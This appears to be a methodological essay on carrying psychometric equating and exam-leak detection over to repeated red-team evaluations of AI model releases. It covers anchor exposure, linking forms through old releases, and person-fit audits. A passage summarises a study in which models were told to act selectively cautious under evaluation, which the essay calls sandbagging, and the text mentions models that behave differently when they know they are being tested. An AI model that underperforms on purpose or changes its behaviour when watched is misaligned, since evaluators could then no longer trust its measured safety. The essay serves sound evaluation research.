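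Forms with equal true scores can still differ in precision. Suppose each of the 200 attacks on one form has a 12% chance of success against a model, while on a second form of 200, 24 attacks always succeed and the rest always fail. Both forms have an average ASR of 12%. Across repeated runs, the ASR on the first form varies with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, while the ASR on the second never changes.

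Random assignment of items to forms is the simplest way to make forms similar. Moses traces it to the Army Alpha, an intelligence test for American recruits in the First World War. Its makers wanted several forms of about equal difficulty to prevent cheating, so they assigned items at random, then checked the forms on real test-takers and dropped some of the forms. Randomly assigned forms can still differ a lot by chance. If the success rates of the attacks in a bank have a standard deviation of 25 points for a given model, the difference in ASR between two random forms of 100 attacks will have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, however often the evaluator repeats each attack.

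Careful matching doesn't guarantee parallel forms. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a new set of 1,205 problems written to match GSM8k, a public test, in the number of steps and the size of the answers. People who saw one new problem among four old ones picked it out 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 of the new problems and 4.1 of the old ones. Two models trained only on data from before 2021 did about equally well on both sets, though such weak models may have failed most of the problems. The researchers still call the two sets "highly similar, but not identically distributed".

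A similar effort with photographs was less successful. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. The researchers matched one of them to the original on how often people agreed with an image's label, but models still scored well below their original accuracy, possibly because the matching relied on a noisy measurement. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that ImageNet's makers kept only images on which people had agreed, which biases any later measurement of agreement on those images.

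### What a specification should fix

Attacks are harder to match in difficulty than arithmetic problems because no simple count of steps predicts how hard an attack is to resist. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that existing safety benchmarks differ in the content they prohibit, the number of attempts they allow, what they count as a refusal, and how they judge and score responses. A specification for repeated rounds should therefore fix at least these features.

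| Feature | What to fix |
|---|---|
| Harm category | The number of items on each topic, with a definition of the harm |
| Attack family | The share of items from each family, and the most that may come from one template |
| Number of turns | The length of the conversation, and the rule for continuing it |
| Tools | What an agent can read and do, and where hostile text may appear |
| Difficulty | The spread of measured success rates across several reference models |
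| Attempts and judging | The attempts per goal, the judge, and the treatment of partial answers |

The rule for continuing a conversation is easy to overlook when building parallel forms. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) describes 904 scenarios that test models' behaviour under pressure. In many of them, the next message is sent only if the model has already shown some weakness, so two models can have conversations of different lengths on the same item. The comparison is fair as long as both rounds use the same rule, but a form in which every conversation runs to the end would be a different test.

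Evaluators should measure difficulty rather than rely on the writers' judgement. Human reviewers checked whether Petrova and Burden's machine-generated scenarios were suitably difficult, and each scenario has a difficulty label. Even so, nearly all models did well on some behaviours, so the scenarios for those behaviours barely distinguished between models.

### How equating works

Equating aims to make scores from different forms interchangeable. Moses lists six requirements. The forms must measure the same thing, under the same conditions, and with equal and high reliability. Test-takers at any level of ability must have no reason to prefer one form. The conversion must not depend on which group of test-takers is used to calculate it. Converting a score to the other form and back must return the original score. Moses treats these as ideals that real tests are unlikely to meet perfectly.

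Linear equating matches the means and standard deviations of the two forms. If X is the new form and Y the old one, a score of x on the new form becomes

μ_Y + (x − μ_X) × σ_Y / σ_X,

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the scores on each form in the same population of test-takers.

Suppose eight reference models take both forms, with 100 attacks in each. On the old form they resist 80 attacks on average, with a standard deviation of 8. On the new form they resist 74, with a standard deviation of 10. The old release resisted 84 attacks on the old form, and the new release resists 85 on the new one, so the ASR seems to have fallen only from 16% to 15%. The equated score of the new release is

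80 + (85 − 74) × 8 / 10 = 88.8.

On the old form's scale, its ASR is therefore 11.2%, and the fall is about five points.

Converting 88.8 back gives 74 + (88.8 − 80) × 10 / 8 = 85, the original score, as it should. An ordinary regression would not recover the original score. If the correlation between the forms is 0.8, a regression predicts a score of 87.0 on the old form, and predicting back from 87.0 gives only 81.0.

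Linear equating works poorly near the top of the scale, where a model that resisted all 100 new attacks would get an impossible score of 100.8. Equipercentile equating avoids this by matching ranks, so a score at the 60th percentile on one form becomes the score at the 60th percentile on the other. But it needs more test-takers. Akın Arıkan and Cohen (2023), in *The Impact of Item Preknowledge on Scaling and Equating*, cite rules of thumb of at least 400 people per form for linear equating and 1,500 for equipercentile equating.

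AI evaluators have far fewer models than that. They can partly compensate by running each model many times, which makes each model's score precise, but eight models still give only rough estimates of the standard deviations. An evaluator who distrusts those estimates can adjust for the means alone, which would turn 85 into 91 and give an ASR of 9% instead of 11.2%. Reporting both figures shows readers how much the result depends on the method.

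One way exam organisations collect data for equating is the random-groups design, in which they give each form to a random half of the candidates, often by alternating the forms as they hand them out. With thousands of candidates, the halves are nearly equal in ability, but if there are only eight models and their scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the averages of two random groups of four would typically differ by nearly 6 points, as much as the forms differ in the example.

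In the single-group design, everyone takes both forms, so the groups can't differ. This suits a small panel of models. For people, it works only if tiredness and practice don't affect the form they take later. A counterbalanced design deals with these order effects by having half the candidates take the forms in reverse order. The fourth design uses anchor items, which appear on both forms, to compare groups that never take the same complete test.

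### When practice looks like an easier form

Practice can contaminate the equating itself, as an American hiring exam for federal jobs showed. *Practice Effects with Traditional Mental Test Items* (Wing, 1980) analysed the results of 66,303 candidates from three sittings in 1974 and 1975. The exam had five scored parts, each for a different ability, and every candidate also took one unscored part, assigned at random. For many candidates, this was another form of one of the five scored parts. The organisers wanted to use these pairs of scores for equating but noticed that candidates usually scored higher on the form they took second. Either that form was easier, or the candidates had improved by practising on the first.

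The organisers reversed the order of the forms at two later sittings. On the tests of induction, deduction and number skills, the form taken second again had the higher average. The gains were about one or two points on parts with 30 questions. Order explains this much better than a difference between the forms does.

If half of the candidates had not taken the forms in reverse order, equating would have carried the practice effect into later candidates' scores. Suppose forms A and B are equally hard and practice adds 1.5 points. If everyone takes B and then A, A looks 1.5 points easier, and the organisation will take 1.5 points off the score of every later candidate who takes only A. If half of the candidates take A first, A looks 1.5 points harder in that half and 1.5 points easier in the other, so the average difference is zero. As with testers who attack two releases in turn, this works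 only if practice helps equally in both orders.

Practice may not explain all of the gains, because the unscored form always came first on four of the five parts, and candidates who guessed that it didn't count may have tried less hard on it. But one of those four parts, a test of judgement, showed only a slight gain, so low effort probably doesn't explain the larger gains on the other three. The cause hardly matters for equating, because practice and low effort on the first form both make the second form look easier than it is.

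A frozen model that starts each attack in a new conversation can't practise, so the order of the forms doesn't affect it. Order can still affect the results, because testers improve during open-ended work and a developer may update a filter between forms. The evaluator should therefore run both forms in the same period, with their attacks mixed in random order.

### The anchor problem

Anchor items let an organisation compare groups that took different forms. If this year's candidates do better on the anchors than last year's, they are probably more able, and any remaining difference in scores reflects the difficulty of the forms. This works only if the anchors represent the whole test. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2*, about a British exam for doctors, found that the anchors were easier than the other questions, though the effect on the equated scores was unclear.

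A more serious problem in repeated red teaming is that the anchor attacks, which are meant to keep the scale constant between rounds, are the most exposed items on the form. An attack can serve as an anchor only if it appears in at least two rounds, so a developer that logs queries to its model will already have every anchor before the later round.

Suppose the old release had an ASR of 20% on all the attacks in its round. The next round reuses a few of those attacks as anchors and adds new attacks that are equally hard to resist. The new release has an ASR of 15% on the new attacks but only 5% on the anchors, because the developer has trained it on them. An evaluator who trusts the anchors will conclude that the release has become much more robust and that the new attacks are unusually hard to resist. Equating on the odds scale then wrongly lowers the 15% to 5%, so the exposure of a few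 anchors distorts the result for attacks that nobody had seen.

Simulations of exams show the same mechanism. Jurich, DeMars and Goodman (2012), in *Investigating the Impact of Compromised Anchor Items on IRT Equating*, found that cheating raised the equated scores of everyone who took the compromised form, including honest candidates. Barri (2013), in *The Impact of Anchor Item Exposure on Mean/Sigma Linking*, found the same. Akın Arıkan and Cohen simulated 40-question forms with ten anchors. The error was small when a small share of candidates knew two of the anchors. In the worst case, 60% of a much weaker group knew all ten, and scores were 8.46 points too high on average. A developer with a full log resembles the worst case, since its model is the only candidate and may have seen every anchor.

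Exam organisations can't check the anchors for exposure before equating. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* explains that equating needs anchors that no candidate knew in advance, but testers need equated scores to find out which questions candidates knew. One solution is to assume that this year's applicants are about as able as last year's, which may be reasonable for a large exam with stable applicants. The equivalent assumption is useless for comparing model releases, because the evaluator is trying to find out whether robustness has changed.

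Broader comparisons of AI models have a related weakness. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) puts scores from 64 benchmarks on one scale, using some of the benchmarks as anchors. The older anchors, such as GSM8k, rely heavily on developers' self-reported scores, and developers have had years to prepare for these benchmarks.

### Linking forms through an old release

Evaluators of AI models can keep a test-taker constant instead of a set of items. A person who takes a test again a year later has changed, whereas a stored copy of a model has not. The evaluator can proceed like this:

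1. In round 1, run form 1 on the old release.
2. In round 2, run form 2 on both the old and the new release.
3. Use the old release's results on the two forms to estimate how much they differ in difficulty.
4. Convert the new release's result to the scale of form 1.

Suppose the old release has an ASR of 20% on form 1 and 30% on form 2, and the new release has an ASR of 18% on form 2. Comparing the published results of the two rounds would show a fall from 20% to 18%. Both releases were tested on form 2, so they can be compared there without equating, and the ASR on that form fell from 30% to 18%. Equating is needed only to place the result in a longer series. The odds of a successful attack on the old release are 1.71 times as high on form 2 as on form 1, so dividing the new release's odds by 1.71 gives an ASR of about 11% on the scale of form 1.

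The method also helps evaluators who discard all their items. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) recommends testing all models at the same time on secret items that are never reused, but concedes that this makes models from different rounds harder to compare. Running an old release in each round links the results across rounds without repeating an attack.

Psychometricians call this common-person linking. Li and colleagues used it for their adaptive test ATLAS. They divided each large benchmark into sets of at least 100 items, estimated item difficulty separately in each set, and then put the estimates on one scale. They could do this because every model had answered every item, which few people would be able to do.

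The link depends on several conditions, the first of which is continued access to older models. Developers withdraw old releases, after which nobody can run a new form on them. An evaluator should secure access for at least one further round, or include some open-weight models, which anyone can download and store.

The old release must also be the same system as before, including its filters, instructions and settings. If the developer has since added a filter, the old release will resist more attacks on form 2, so the form will look easier to resist than it is and the new release will get too little credit. The evaluator can check for changes by rerunning part of form 1 on the old release and having the same judge score the original and new responses. This check works even if the developer has seen the attacks, because if it has used them to patch the system, the evaluator will see the ASR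 fall. The evaluator should also run form 2 on both releases at about the same time, so that the developer can't use the old release's log to prepare the new one.

A single reference model is not enough, because two forms can be equally hard for one model and not for another. Suppose one form consists of attacks with a = 2 and b = 0.5, and the other of attacks with a = 0.5 and b = −1. In the logistic model, both forms have an ASR of 27% against an old release with θ = 1, so they appear equally difficult. Against a new release with θ = 1.5, the ASR would be 12% on the first form and 22% on the second. The evaluator needs some reference models that are less robust than the old release and some that are more robust, preferably from several developers.

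Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, show how a larger panel can work. They used 20 reference models, plus one that guesses at random, to fit a curve relating scores on an original benchmark to scores on a similar new one. The method matches percentiles, much like equipercentile equating. In one illustration, a model scores 60% on the new benchmark. The curve predicts 37% on the original, but the model scores 72%, which suggests that its score there is inflated by 35 points. The benchmarks measured abilities such as arithmetic, so a curve for red-team attacks would have to be fitted to new data. It would also be unreliable for a release more robust than every model on the panel.

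Finally, evaluators should not base the link on attacks chosen because they beat one of the reference models. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends turning successful attacks into regression tests, which developers rerun after each change to check that old faults have not returned. This is good engineering practice, but a link based on attacks that testers found on the old release will give the new release too much credit.

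Even when all these conditions hold, errors build up over a long series. If each link has an independent error of about three points, a chain of four links has an error of about six. The evaluator can link distant rounds directly by keeping the same open-weight models on the panel for several years. But the panel can't correct for knowledge about evaluations that only the newest release has.

### Generating attacks from templates

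Using a new form every round requires many new items, which are slow to write by hand. In automatic item generation, a specialist writes a template and a program fills in the variable parts. As Sommer and Arendasy explain, radicals are the features that affect an item's difficulty or discrimination, and incidentals are surface features that do not. In an arithmetic problem, the number of steps might be a radical and the names of the people an incidental. Items with the same radicals and different incidentals are called clones or isomorphs.

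For an attack on an AI agent, likely radicals include the attack family, the type of harm, the number of turns, and the tools available. Likely incidentals include company names, dates, and the order of irrelevant files. *SIRAJ* (2025) describes a generator that follows such a plan for 16 agents. It combined each agent with four categories of risk, then wrote six harmful outcomes for each combination and five test cases for each outcome, which makes 1,920 test cases. The five cases for an outcome may be close to clones, or they may differ in ways that affect difficulty.

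Whether a feature is incidental depends on the models, so evaluators need to test it. Changing a company name, for example, could matter if a filter blocks particular names. One suitable method is metamorphic testing, which *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as testing how a system's behaviour should relate across related inputs. An evaluator can change one feature at a time, run both versions many times on several reference models, and compare the success rates. A feature that consistently raises or lowers them is a radical, and the specification should control it.

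Clones also provide less information than the same number of independent attacks. Suppose a form has 20 templates with ten clones each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.6. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, by the same formula used for attempts by the same tester. The 200 attacks provide only as much information as about 31 independent ones, and the standard error of a 12% ASR rises from 2.3 to 5.8 points.

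The more alike two clones are, the easier they are to equate, because they are more likely to be equally difficult. But similarity also makes exposure worse, because a developer who has seen one clone can better prepare for the other. People gain almost as much from practice when the second form has only surface changes as when it is identical. Wing also found that practice helped most on questions built according to specific rules, such as continuing a series of letters, and generators produce this kind of question.

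As an alternative to clones, Sommer and Arendasy describe psychometrically matched instances, which have the same difficulty and discrimination but different radicals. In red teaming, an evaluator might replace an exposed attack with one from another family that succeeds about as often against each reference model. The evaluator would still have to keep the mix of families constant, for example by swapping families between topics. Matched instances are harder to produce than clones because the evaluator has to test many candidates to find a match.

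### When a paraphrase counts as a new item

Rewording last year's attacks with a language model produces a new form only if preparing for the originals helps no more with the paraphrases than with independently written attacks from the same population. Different wording alone doesn't establish this. A small change in wording may also make an attack much weaker or stronger, which would make the paraphrase a poor replacement for the original.

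ConStat makes a similar distinction. If a model does well on the original questions but worse on rephrased ones, it has learned their wording. If it does worse only on newly written questions, it has learned the particular problems. To test their method, Dekoninck and colleagues trained some models on rephrased benchmark questions. They expected this training to show up when they compared the original questions with new ones, but not when they compared them with paraphrases. A form made of paraphrases would not detect this kind of preparation.

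An evaluator can test the claim with retired attacks and two copies of an open-weight model, much as a developer can measure practice effects. The evaluator gives one copy safety training on the original attacks and the other the same amount of training on unrelated safety material. The evaluator then tests both copies on the original attacks, the paraphrases, and new attacks from the same families, all matched for difficulty beforehand.

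| Attacks | ASR without the originals in training | ASR with the originals in training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 20% | 4% | 16 points |
| Paraphrases | 20% | 6% | 14 points |
| Newly written | 20% | 14% | 6 points |

Training on the originals produced a general 6-point drop in attack success rate (ASR). ASR fell by 14 points on the paraphrases, nearly as much as the 16 points on the originals, so the paraphrases cannot be treated as new items. If their ASR had fallen by only about 6 points, the evaluator could treat them as new for a developer that trains in a similar way.

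The result may not carry over to a large commercial model. A developer might train its model on thousands of variants of each logged attack, and the model would then resist paraphrases that worked on the evaluator's smaller model. The evaluator should repeat the test with a copy of the smaller model trained on such variants. Until a paraphrase passes that test, it should be listed under the same entry as the original in the record of which developers have seen each attack.

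## Detecting compromised items

An evaluator's record shows which attacks a developer could have logged, but not which of them the developer used or whether it obtained others elsewhere. Exam organisations face the same uncertainty, so they search candidates' answers for signs that some people knew a question in advance.

### Signs of a leak

In psychometrics, item drift is a change in an item's parameters over time. Suppose an attack has a = 2 and b = 0.5 in the two-parameter model. Models with θ = 0 resist it 27% of the time, and models with θ = 1 resist it 73% of the time. If developers then train 40% of the models at each θ on this attack, and those models always resist it, the two rates rise to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.27 = 56% and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.73 = 84%. A logistic curve through these points has a ≈ 1.4 and b ≈ −0.2. The attack has become easier to resist, and it separates robust models from weak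 ones less sharply, because the trained models resist it whatever their θ.

A general gain in robustness would leave the difficulty parameter b unchanged, so the evaluator has to look for attacks that have become easier to resist relative to the others.

Results on leaked items are also correlated. Suppose models with θ = 0.5 resist each of two such attacks half the time. If the results are independent, they resist both 25% of the time. If developers train 40% of these models so that they always resist both attacks, the resistance rate rises to 70% for each attack and 55% for both, compared with 49% for both if the results were independent. Psychometricians use the term "local dependence" for an association that remains after controlling for θ.

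Each of these signs can have an innocent cause. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* points out that a question may become easier because the new candidates are better prepared, and that two questions may be locally dependent because their content is similar. A leak is a more likely explanation if the same questions become easier, discriminate less and grow more dependent together. The researchers tested this on real answers from 920 applicants to German medical schools. For 10% of the applicants, they changed 90% of the answers on 11 of the 80 questions to correct ones. An indicator combining the three signs found all 11 questions at a false-positive rate of 5%. When only 5% of applicants had prior knowledge, it found 91% of the questions, while local dependence alone found 73%. When 2.5% had prior knowledge, local dependence found 9%.

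### Detection methods in exams

An adaptive test gives each question mainly to people whose ability suits it, so the share who answer correctly should stay fairly steady. Liu, Han and Li (2019), in *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, use this to monitor questions day by day. They fit a curve to each question's share of wrong answers and flag the question if that share falls significantly. In their simulations, 500 people a day took a 40-question test from a bank of 400 for a month. When thieves leaked questions in the first four days, the method caught between 94% and nearly 100% of the leaked questions, with false-positive rates of 4% to 8%. When leaks began at random times, it caught 68% of the questions that spread slowest and nearly all of those that spread fastest.

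The method takes time to detect a leak. In the first scenario, it took about 17 days to flag the slowest leaks, and by then a candidate had a 58% chance of knowing the answer. An AI developer can use an attack from its log before the next round starts, so the first suspicious result may come from the round the evaluator wants to trust.

Liu and colleagues also applied the method to 2,905 questions from a working exam and flagged 32 at a 5% significance level. Chance alone should produce about 145 flags at that level, so the 32 are little evidence that any question had leaked. *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020) proposes a similar monitoring method that also allows for changes in the candidates from one sitting to the next. Even then, a sudden change in how candidates perform on a question may come from a new school curriculum rather than a leak.

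Other methods try to identify test-takers with prior knowledge of the questions. McLeod, Lewis and Thissen (2003), in *A Bayesian method for the detection of item preknowledge*, calculate the odds that a test-taker has prior knowledge and update them after each answer. Suppose an honest test-taker has a 20% chance of solving a hard question, and one with prior knowledge, who may have seen it, has a 60% chance. A correct answer triples the odds of prior knowledge, and a wrong one halves them. On an easy question, where the chances are 90% and 95%, a correct answer hardly changes the odds. If 5% of test-takers have prior knowledge, someone who solves three of these hard questions has a 59% chance of being one of them.

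*Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* reports that, on a 28-question test, this index caught 80% of the people with prior knowledge (its sensitivity) and cleared 97% of the others (its specificity). But 15 of the 28 questions had leaked, far more than an exam organisation would want. Even at this accuracy, if 50 of 1,000 candidates had prior knowledge, the index would flag 40 of them and about 29 honest candidates.

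The dissertation *Detecting test cheating using a Deterministic, gated item response theory model* introduces a gated model that gives each person a true ability and a cheating ability. Everyone answers the secure questions with their true ability, but cheaters answer the exposed ones with their cheating ability. The model flags people whose cheating ability is very probably higher than their true ability. For AI releases, true ability would be robustness to fresh attacks, and cheating ability would be robustness to reused ones.

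*Item pre-knowledge true prevalence in clinical anatomy* (Severo, Silva-Pereira and colleagues, 2019) tested the gated model on simulated exams with 200 students, 100 questions and 20 reused items. The model's sensitivity ranged from 60% to 91% and its specificity from 78% to 98%. When 5% of the students cheated, only about one in seven of the students it flagged had cheated. It flagged at most 3.4% of students in six real anatomy exams, compared with an average of at least 23% in every simulated scenario. The simulations evidently differed from the real exams in some important way, so the simulated error rates may not apply to real exams.

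| Method | What it looks for | What the tester must know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential monitoring | An item that becomes easier over time | Results from before the leak, and many test-takers of suitable ability |
| Bayesian log odds | Correct answers that are unlikely at the person's ability | Item parameters from before the leak, and how likely prior knowledge is |
| Gated model | Higher ability on exposed items than on secure ones | Which items are exposed and which are secure |
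| Local dependence | Items that people get right together more often than ability explains | How dependent the items normally are |

*Advancing test security* warns that most methods for finding people with prior knowledge work much less well if testers mislabel the leaked items. *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (2019) describes a method that avoids labels by looking for suspicious people and items at the same time, using both answers and response times. Response times would probably be less useful for AI models, because a language model's response time depends largely on the length of its answer and the load on the server.

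### Models trained on known items

With AI models, researchers can deliberately leak items and check whether a method finds them. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) did this with models that Dekoninck and colleagues had trained on benchmark questions. The paper treats a leak as differential item functioning, meaning that an item is easier for some test-takers than for others of the same ability.

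Xiao and Cheng first tried to compare models that could have seen a benchmark with models too old to have seen it. In a set of 12 models, none was old enough to serve as a comparison for 9 of the 11 benchmarks. A larger set of 69 models included a few that were old enough, but they were so weak that the sign of the estimated effect on one benchmark depended on how the researchers weighted the questions.

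They then compared each model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases, and subtracted the same gap for a clean base model. Models trained on the test questions had an average gap of 19 percentage points. Models trained only on legitimate practice material had none, though there were only two of them. The method detected 62% to 75% of the models trained on the original questions. It missed every model trained on the paraphrases, but those models had an average gap of 33 points between paraphrases and newly written questions.

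The method detects training on a benchmark much better than it identifies particular leaked questions. It flagged 215 questions, but Xiao and Cheng attribute these flags to paraphrases that were harder for models in general. On one benchmark, even clean models did 21 points worse on the paraphrases. Without a clean model for comparison, an evaluator would have mistaken this drop for a leak.

Among 47 public models, contamination barely changed the rankings, apparently because the models had similar exposure. This finding offers little reassurance when comparing successive releases, because the developer may have trained only the newer one on the old attacks.

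Errors in the answer key can also reveal training on a test. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the responses of 114 models to identify probable errors in seven benchmarks. One reward model, a type of model that scores other models' answers, agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on the benchmark data, or its developer may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. A red-team evaluator could similarly check harmless requests that the old form mislabels as harmful. If a new release refuses those but answers comparable harmless requests, it may have learned the form's labels.

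### Person-fit statistics

A person-fit statistic measures how plausible a whole pattern of responses is for a test-taker of a given ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, whose short tests came up earlier, also used one called l_z to audit models. Let P be the probability that a model with the estimated θ resists an attack, and let x be 1 if it resists and 0 if it does not. The log-likelihood of the pattern is

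l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)],

where the sum runs over all the attacks. Then

l_z = (l − expected value of l) / standard deviation of l.

Suppose a model is expected to resist each of two weak attacks 90% of the time and each of two strong ones 10% of the time. If it resists both weak attacks and neither strong one, l_z is 0.7. If it resists one weak and one strong attack, l_z is −2.7, and if it resists only the two strong attacks, l_z is −6.0. The score is two out of four in all three cases, but the last pattern is very unlikely for this model.

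To create test cases, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They used three versions of the instruction and 196 items from HarmBench. They told some models to be cautious on every item, and others only in their weakest category of harm or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the threshold so that l_z flagged 10% of 171 ordinary models. With each version of the instruction, l_z flagged 80% to 100% of the runs in which caution was selective. There were only 10 or 11 runs of each kind, so these rates are rough.

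The statistic flagged only 35% of the models that were cautious throughout. Such a model can look like an ordinary model with a higher θ. A second test compared each model's new θ with an earlier estimate and flagged 84% of these runs.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues designed the audit to detect providers that change a model but keep its name, and to detect sandbagging, which usually means deliberate underperformance. They count the cautious models as sandbagging because those models hid how readily they normally comply, even though this made them look safer. They did not test the audit on any model trained on leaked attacks.

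A leak might produce similar patterns, since a model trained on a few strong attacks could resist those and still fail against weaker ones. This hasn't been tested, but an evaluator could train copies of an open model on 5%, 20% and 50% of a form and see how often l_z flags each copy. l_z may miss a leak if the developer has trained on the whole form, because the model may then resist every attack more often, much like the uniformly cautious models. And if all attacks on a form are equally strong, every pattern with the same total is equally likely, so l_z can't distinguish between them. The test for a change in θ doesn't solve the problem either, because a new release is supposed to differ from the old one.

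A more immediate use of the audit is to check that an old release kept as a reference is still the same system. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared responses from 16 model services with earlier responses to the same 500 items and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. On one benchmark, one service's results differed from its results two months earlier on 34% of the items, while ordinary variation would explain about 2%.

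### Traces of training on a text

Training on a text usually makes the model assign it a higher probability. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much a single exposure raises that probability. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, with the chosen documents added to the data. The original model, trained on the same data without the added documents, served as the reference.

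The main analysis used 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before. One exposure raised a document's log-probability by an average of 0.0221 nats per token relative to its held-out partner, or about 2% more probability per token. The difference was in the expected direction in 85.4% of pairs. The average effect is clear, and random assignment makes it hard to attribute to anything other than exposure.

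A single document is much harder to judge because the effect varies widely between documents. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the main method identified only 3.8% of the documents in the model's training data, and a refined statistic raised this to 8.8%. If only 0.2% of the suspected documents had been in the training data, more than 99% of those the main method flagged would be false positives. Documents repeated in the training data are easier to detect. Among research papers, the method identified 6% of those inserted once and 79% of those inserted eight times, though the second figure is based on only about 100 pairs.

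Groups of documents give much stronger evidence. With the best reference model, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection at the 5% significance level. With the published model from just before this stage of training, the test needed 87 pairs. The later training that turned the model into an assistant left 89% of the effect.

The method needs three things that outside evaluators often lack: the probability the model assigns to each token, a closely related reference model, and comparable texts that were not in the training data. Without a reference model, the methods Banaei and colleagues tested did little better than chance. Comparable texts matter just as much, because research papers the model had never seen still gained 0.042 nats per token, apparently because it had trained on other papers. This was more than the extra gain from training on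 a paper itself. When the researchers compared 13 unseen papers with unseen posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

An evaluator can create suitable comparisons by writing attacks in matched pairs, then sending a randomly chosen attack from each pair to the developer's model and keeping the other offline. If the next release assigns higher probability to the attacks that were sent than to those kept offline, this is evidence that the developer trained on the logged attacks. But developers often train models to produce a safe reply without training them to predict the attack, which might leave a weaker trace. The figure of 13 pairs also comes from an experiment with ordinary documents and one small model, so it may not apply to attacks. Even a clear trace would show only that the developer had used the attacks,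 not that this had distorted the score.

### Few models and uneven progress

Exam methods rely on hundreds or thousands of test-takers, while a red-team evaluator may have a panel of 20 models. If one of them has trained on the old attacks, it makes up 5% of the panel. At that share, checks for local dependence missed some leaks even among 920 people. Models also share training data and methods, so 20 models provide less independent evidence than 20 people. Land and Bikel measured how panel size affects the search for faulty labels. With 114 models on the panel, 98% of the 100 most suspicious-looking items were mislabelled, compared with about 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven.

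Local dependence appears only when some models have learned the attacks and others have not, so running one release many times doesn't replace a larger panel. If the release has learned two attacks, it will resist both in nearly every run, but its remaining failures will still be independent of each other.

Evaluators also have no stable population of models against which to measure drift. Suppose an attack has a = 2 and b = 0.5, and fresh attacks put a new release at θ = 1.5. The predicted attack success rate (ASR) is then 12%. If the observed ASR is 2%, the attack's b seems to have fallen to about −0.45. Without the fresh attacks, the evaluator could explain the same result with a θ of about 2.45 and no drift.

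Drift may also come from real progress, because safeguards don't improve equally against all attacks. Suppose a developer finds a general way to stop agents from obeying instructions hidden in documents. All the old attacks of this kind would become easier to resist, and their results would move together across models with the fix, so they would look like leaked items. Fresh attacks of the same kind can again help distinguish real progress from leaks.

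All of these methods can fail to detect evaluation meta-knowledge. If this knowledge makes a model more cautious on old and new attacks alike, no item drifts relative to the others, and the responses still fit the two-parameter model with a higher θ.

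## A protocol for repeated evaluations

An evaluator often can't tell from a model's answers whether the developer has trained it on old attacks. It is therefore safer to plan the rounds so that comparisons between them are valid either way. The protocol below lists the methods discussed so far in the order an evaluator would use them.

| Step | Source of bias it addresses | Where the evidence comes from |
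|---|---|---|
| State the claim and the attack population | Comparing rates that estimate different things | Red-team studies |
| Build the bank and divide it at random | Forms of unequal difficulty; attacks kept because they beat one release | Exams and sampling theory; arithmetic and image benchmarks |
| Log which developers have seen each attack | Exposure | Experiments that trained models on test items |
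| Use a fresh form each round, and run it on the old release too | Exposure; form difficulty | Model benchmarks, mostly of ability |
| Rotate the testers and balance their order | Tester skill | People only |
| Add open-ended attack | Defences fitted to a fixed form | Red-team studies |
| Freeze the judge, or recalibrate it | Judge change | Red-team studies |
| Retire used forms, then publish them | Exposure in later rounds; faulty items | Exams; simulations of AI developers |
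| Report the score with its exposure history | None directly, but readers can allow for what remains | Reviews of developers' reports |

The evidence for balancing the testers' order comes from ability tests and medical trials. It may well apply to red-teaming, since many testers are people, but the contests provided only indirect evidence that testers learn. The case for retiring forms is also incomplete, because we don't know how quickly a real developer makes a logged attack useless.

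No step fully deals with evaluation meta-knowledge, so the evaluator also has to remove cues that real attacks lack.

### Planning the series

"The new release is more robust" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that, with its standard filters and one attempt per attack, the new release resists single-message English jailbreaks on eleven named topics more often than the old one. For an agent, the claim should also name the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face notes that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one (quoted in EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

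*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends registering in advance the harm categories, the rates the test should detect, the sampling plan and the decision rule. Otherwise an evaluator can choose the claim after seeing the results. If an evaluator tests ten independent topics at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant difference even if the release has not changed.

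The claim should cover only the population the attacks came from. Kaur compared two public attack sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the attack prompts resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled the queries. But those queries came from ordinary users, not attackers, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. An evaluator therefore can't show that a bank matches what attackers do, and should not describe the result as robustness to real-world attacks.

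When dividing the bank, the evaluator should randomly assign whole templates to forms within each topic, so that no two forms contain clones of the same attack. The evaluator should also keep both releases out of any screening of the attacks, and record which models helped create or tune those attacks. After testing, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* found that one of its attacks had been built using a version of a tested model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write prompts and choose attack settings, so that model's result may look worse than it should.

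### Running a round

The evaluator runs each fresh form on both the old and new releases, so that the old release's results link the form to earlier ones. The evaluator should therefore arrange access to the old release early, because a host may withdraw it. MLCommons selected ten systems for its benchmark but lost two when the company hosting them changed its catalogue.

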